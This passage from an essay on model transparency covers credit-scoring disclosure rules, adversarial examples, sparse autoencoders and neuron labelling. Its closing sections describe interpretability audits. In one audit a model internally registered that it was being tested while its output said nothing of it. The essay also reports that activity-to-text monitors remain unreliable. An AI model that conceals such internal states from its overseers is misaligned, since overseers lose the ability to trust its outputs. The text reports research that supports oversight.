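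Trade secrets are a better reason to hide feature names. Under the EU definition quoted in the judgment, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A cleverly engineered feature could easily qualify. If a lender discovers that the slope of a customer's monthly balance predicts default, a competitor who learns this can quickly copy the feature. But much of a scorecard's value may be in its weights and bins, which Regulation B lets lenders keep secret.

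People can also game a model's features. Lipton notes that they can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Someone who owes 2,000 on a limit of 4,000 is using 50% of it. If the bank raises the limit to 8,000, the ratio drops to 25%, though the person is no better able to repay. Lipton adds that FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings, and even suggest guides to improving them.

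The strength of this argument depends on the feature. Borrowers can honestly lower a count of late payments only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If a feature is easy to manipulate without changing the risk, the lender could look for a better one. Hiding the feature's name may not protect it for long, because people tell each other what raised their scores.

In fraud detection, by contrast, the people most eager to read an explanation are the ones the model is supposed to catch. A thief who learns that the bank flags payments above 500 at night will make smaller payments or pay during the day. A cardholder whose payment the bank has blocked by mistake mainly needs a quick way to confirm that they made it.

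### Whether an auditor is enough

In fraud detection, keeping the features secret from the public is easy to defend as long as somebody independent can inspect them. Defenders of secrecy often extend this argument to lending, proposing that an auditor learn the features' names and everyone else trust the auditor.

An auditor with the feature names and raw data can do most of what the outsider with the card-fraud file couldn't: look for protected traits and obvious proxies, ask whether each feature makes sense, and consider what would happen if customers or thieves changed their habits. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act supports this scrutiny by letting authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the regulator that supervises the system.

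Auditors are much less useful for finding mistakes about individuals. Suppose 1% of a lender's 100,000 files contain a wrong count of late payments. An auditor who checks 500 files at random will see about five of the 1,000 wrong ones. Even those five may look fine to the auditor, whereas a borrower who knew the lender's count could check it against their own bank statements.

CK's case shows the same thing. She had been refused a €10 contract and told that her credit was very good, so she had reason to doubt the explanation before any authority looked at it. The Court of Justice also treated disclosure to an authority as a way to decide how much of the secret information she should get, not as a substitute for disclosure to her.

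An auditor also can't ask the lender what a learned feature refers to if the lender doesn't know either.

### What the rules treat as known, and to whom

These rules differ in who has to learn something, and in what they have to learn:

| Rule | Who learns something | What they learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicants | The principal factors | Weights, and how or why a factor counted |
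| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | People subject to automated decisions | Which personal data the system used, and how | The full formula, and trade secrets if an authority or court agrees |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably the full list of features |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documentation they need for their work | Documentation they don't need |
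| Colorado's law | Customers whom a bank refuses using AI | All the data the AI used | Possibly the features calculated from the data |

None of these rules clearly requires that the people a model affects know all of its features. Regulation B comes closest to requiring creditors to name features, but only the few that counted most against an applicant. The European judgment focuses more on whether the person can understand the explanation, but a company may be able to satisfy it by talking about raw data.

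The rules are evidence of what institutions demand after weighing understanding against secrecy, cost and fraud, but they don't determine what transparency is. For example, the CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars in May 2025 didn't make any credit model harder to understand.

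## Known inputs, unknown internal features in neural networks

An explanation based on raw data relies on people recognising the data, as they usually do with photos and text. But a neural network calculates thousands of further quantities from a photo before classifying it, and someone who has seen every pixel may have no idea which of those quantities mattered.

Familiar inputs are still useful because customers can check them for mistakes, and methods such as LIME can vary them to measure how the output changes. But neither the checks nor these methods show what happens inside the network.

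Many networks end with a weighted sum. If a network tells cats from dogs, its last step might be

score = b + w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x) + …

where x is the photo, f1, f2 and so on are quantities that the earlier layers calculate from it, and a positive score means a cat. Read as a rule about the f's, this is the same sort of formula as the loan score, but nobody has named the f's. Read as a rule about pixels, it has inputs that people can look at, but it takes millions of calculations. Lipton's credit to networks for working on raw inputs applies only to the second reading. Defenders of a network can't take the short formula from one reading and the familiar inputs from the other. If they want people to follow a rule, people need to know the features in which that rule is written.

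### Patterns that predict but that people can't see

The classic evidence that networks and people use different features comes from adversarial examples, which are photos altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these changes exploit real patterns in the photos that people can't see but that help predict the right answer. Earlier researchers had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations.

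"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a photo x into a number, scaled to average zero. Let y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each photo.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature responding to pointed ears has an average of 0.8. If an attacker can lower it by 0.1, the average is still 0.7 and the feature remains a good guide. Another feature adds up the 3,072 colour values of a small photo with weights of 0.02 or −0.02, and has an average of 0.2. If the attacker shifts each colour value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, a change nobody would notice, the average drops by about 0.6, from 0.2 to about −0.4, and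 the feature points to the wrong animal.

To test whether networks can get by on features like the second one, Ilyas and colleagues took a photo of, say, a dog and changed it slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat. They labelled it "cat", although people still saw a dog. They did this to a whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary photos with correct labels. These are the percentages it got right on two sets of photos:

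| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed photos, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed photos, one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising because every dog there might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test a cat. The 43.7% has to come from patterns that people can't see, despite the visible patterns leading the network to wrong answers.

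Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from the features of a network that resists attacks. For each original photo, they took an unrelated photo and adjusted it until the resistant network's last-layer features for the two photos matched. Ordinary training on the adjusted photos produced a network with good accuracy on both normal and attacked photos.

The experiment drew several replies. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. This leakage can't explain the accuracy in the version with fixed labels, where the visible features are misleading. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

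It is less clear whether people could get to know these features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with recognisable ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. The first group may be easier to interpret than it looks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. But they chose from a short list of labels, which is much easier than saying what the pattern is. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the theory, describes non-robust features as looking like noise to people.

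Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on features that people can't see, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is slightly too strong. The explanation "The network also used a pattern that you can't see" is faithful and anyone can understand it, but it doesn't help anyone check the answer.

### How a network learned and what it learned

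Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of ignorance about a trained network. People may not know how training changed the network in response to the data. They may also not know what it learned, meaning which aspects of the data explain its success. Most discussions of black boxes treat these as one problem, but researchers can reduce one kind of ignorance without reducing the other.

For instance, researchers have trained networks on data made of dots scattered over a sphere and tracked how much information each layer holds about the input and the answer as training goes on. The results give some insight into how networks learn, and that insight doesn't depend on what the dots represent.

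Particle physicists have worked out what a neural network used without examining its weights. They simulated collisions, some of which involved a hypothetical new particle, and reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer carried any information. In one version of the simulation, the network could then no longer pick out the collisions involving the new particle, so it must have been relying on the mass. In another version, it kept some of its ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

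However, they could only remove quantities they already had names for. If a network found traces of a particle that no theory predicts, physicists might not know which quantities to try removing. A bank could have the same problem if its network found a spending pattern that no loan officer had thought of.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

To find out what a network learned without guessing in advance, researchers have to look inside it. At any one point, its internal activity is a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one thing. A well-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

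The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons could store each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activity a as

a ≈ c + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3 + …

Here c is a constant, d1, d2 and so on are the directions, and each z says how strongly a feature is present. The autoencoder calculates the z's from a and turns any negative ones into zeros. Training adjusts it to minimise

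(squared error of the approximation) + λ·(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The second term is a penalty that keeps most of the z's at zero, and λ sets how severe it is.

Suppose a network has two neurons, the list of directions is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is zero. The autoencoder could represent an activity of (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, for a total of 2.8, or as 2 of the third direction, for a total of 2. Both are exact, so the penalty favours the single feature, which has the smaller total. Two neurons can therefore yield three features, and the few thousand neurons in a real network can yield millions in the same way.

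Anyone with the weights of the network and the autoencoder can calculate every z. This makes the new feature space explicit, but it becomes known only if somebody can say what the features refer to.

### Labelling the features

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually give a language model the passages in which a feature is most active and ask it to describe what they have in common. The resulting label might be "Colorado", for example. To test the label, researchers give it to a second model, without the feature's activity, and have that model predict which new passages will activate the feature. In a stricter test, the model predicts how active the feature will be at each word.

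Some of the best recent results are for plain neurons rather than autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by running experiments on them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

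The last test is impressive because a vague description wouldn't pass it. The 95% figure is easier to misread. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages will activate the neuron. Colorado is also easier to tell apart from random text than from Utah, so a label like "American states" could score quite well even if the neuron responds only to Colorado.

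Descriptions also work best when a feature is strongly active. In the intruder test described earlier, people did better with a feature's strongest examples than overall, and Tigges and colleagues described strong activity most precisely. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the model depends most on strong activity. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they studied, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

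Even a perfect label doesn't show that the network has learned the feature. A language model with random weights still begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, and it gives "Colorado" the same meaningless list every time. An autoencoder could find the direction those numbers define, and a labeller could name it correctly, even though the network was never trained. A label's score therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the score for a random network or for random directions. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline.

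### How many features there are

Whoever trains an autoencoder chooses how many features it will list. This choice matters because a longer list can break up features in a shorter one, as well as add features the shorter one missed.

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with six features can learn exactly these directions. It represents a red square as 1 of "red" plus 1 of "square", which gives a penalty of 2. An autoencoder with nine features can learn one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "red square" direction lies halfway between "red" and "square", and only √2 of it is needed to reproduce the same activity, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the nine combined features, although the network itself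 uses six.

Both lists are accurate, and each feature in them has an obvious name. But the longer list doesn't show that the network treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a list could have one feature for every example in the data, which would explain nothing. Anthropic has trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, and its researchers suspected that there might be orders of magnitude more to find. Some of those could be new, and others could be combinations of simpler features, like "red square".

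Everyday concepts don't determine the right number of features either. "Dog" could be one feature, or hundreds for different breeds. People understand both "dog" and "greyhound", so a feature being understandable doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

### What the list leaves out

An autoencoder's approximation is never perfect, and the part it misses has no label. Researchers can measure how much the missing part matters by replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's version and running the rest of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model perform about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

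He thinks many people missed this because papers reported the damage as a change in loss. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but reversing it takes far more computing power, because models improve more and more slowly as they get better.

Leo Gao, who has worked on these autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed, and added that researchers should also measure how well they can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but pointed out that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful. The estimate is two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better. But Bushnaq's complaint about units still applies, including to the 2.9% increase in loss that Tigges and colleagues report, because readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much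 computing power that increase represents.

### Mechanisms that may have no nameable parts

Better autoencoders would shrink the remainder, but some researchers doubt that any list of features could be complete. The assumption behind such a list, which they call the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network represents everything as directions, that each direction stands for one thing people can understand, and that a long enough list would therefore describe the whole network. Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many recognisable things as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way.

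A quantity can have a clear function in a computation without representing anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The inputs for which the counter reaches 7 would probably have nothing in common, but anyone who reads the program can understand the counter. A network could contain similar quantities. Nubank's 517th number might be one of them, an intermediate result that doesn't correspond to anything about payments or shops.

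A feature's function may also vary with context. A feature that signals whether a noun is singular or plural in one kind of sentence can look much more specialised in the passages that activate it most. A label based on those passages would then be wrong about what the feature does elsewhere.

A system can act on knowledge that it doesn't explicitly represent, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched a huge number of continuations and that move did better on average. The program has a number for how good each move is, but it may have no feature for the reason. If this can happen in language models, checking every feature and finding no signs of deception doesn't show that the model won't deceive anyone.

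The chess example is weaker evidence about networks than it seems, because AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs outside its network. Even the sceptics would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. But the example is enough for their purpose, which is to show that a system can work this way.

Supporters can also reply that an incomplete list of features can still be useful. Finding a feature that tracks deception would be valuable even if failing to find one proved nothing. The sceptics accept this, and mainly object to the plan to declare a model safe after going through all of its features.

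Tigges and colleagues may have the best answer to the problem of the counter. They identify a neuron by what it does, tracing which parts of the network drive it and which parts use its output, and treat the texts that activate it as secondary. They find that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Described this way, a counter would be a known feature, at least to an audience that understands counting steps, though a bank customer would learn very little from the description.

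In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network behind many of the early discoveries, were easy to interpret. He finds that 99 to 100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If he is right, nobody needs to choose how long the list of features should be, because the network's own neurons are those features. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

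testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether it carries over to models with secret architectures. The post also recalls that researchers took up this kind of work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that people have tested only on familiar text may fail in exactly those situations.

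### Turning activity into text

Two leading teams have stopped making a complete account their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith and seven colleagues report that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda cites as one influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that researchers were testing it.

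Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such translation is also needed more, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more.

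*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator, a pair of language models trained together. The first model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

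The descriptions are easy to read, but the training doesn't explicitly reward them for being true. Suppose the first model writes "nurse" when the user is a nurse and "pilot" when the user is a pilot, and the second model turns each word back into the right activity. If the two words were swapped in both models, the first would write "pilot" for every nurse and the second would turn "pilot" back into the activity for a nurse. The reconstruction would be just as good, but every description would be false. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text carries the information, but not that the words have their usual meanings.

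Such a complete swap is unlikely, because both models start as copies of the model they describe and so begin with ordinary English. Smaller shifts in meaning would be harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents with the tool did better than those without it.

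This kind of text describes a network's activity at one point in one passage. It doesn't identify what any single number or direction stands for, and it doesn't provide a list of features that someone could check for gaps. It makes a claim, such as "the model suspects a test", that other methods can confirm or refute. If the claim holds up, people have learned something true about the model at that moment, but its feature space is as unknown as before.

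The Jacobian lens, another tool at Anthropic, is closer to a list of features because it uses one fixed set of weights per layer to turn activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably brings out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Part of the improvement comes from filtering out spurious words afterwards. This makes the output easier to read, but a word that looks spurious to a person could reflect something real that they didn't expect.

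Some of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already use tools that turn model activity into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.
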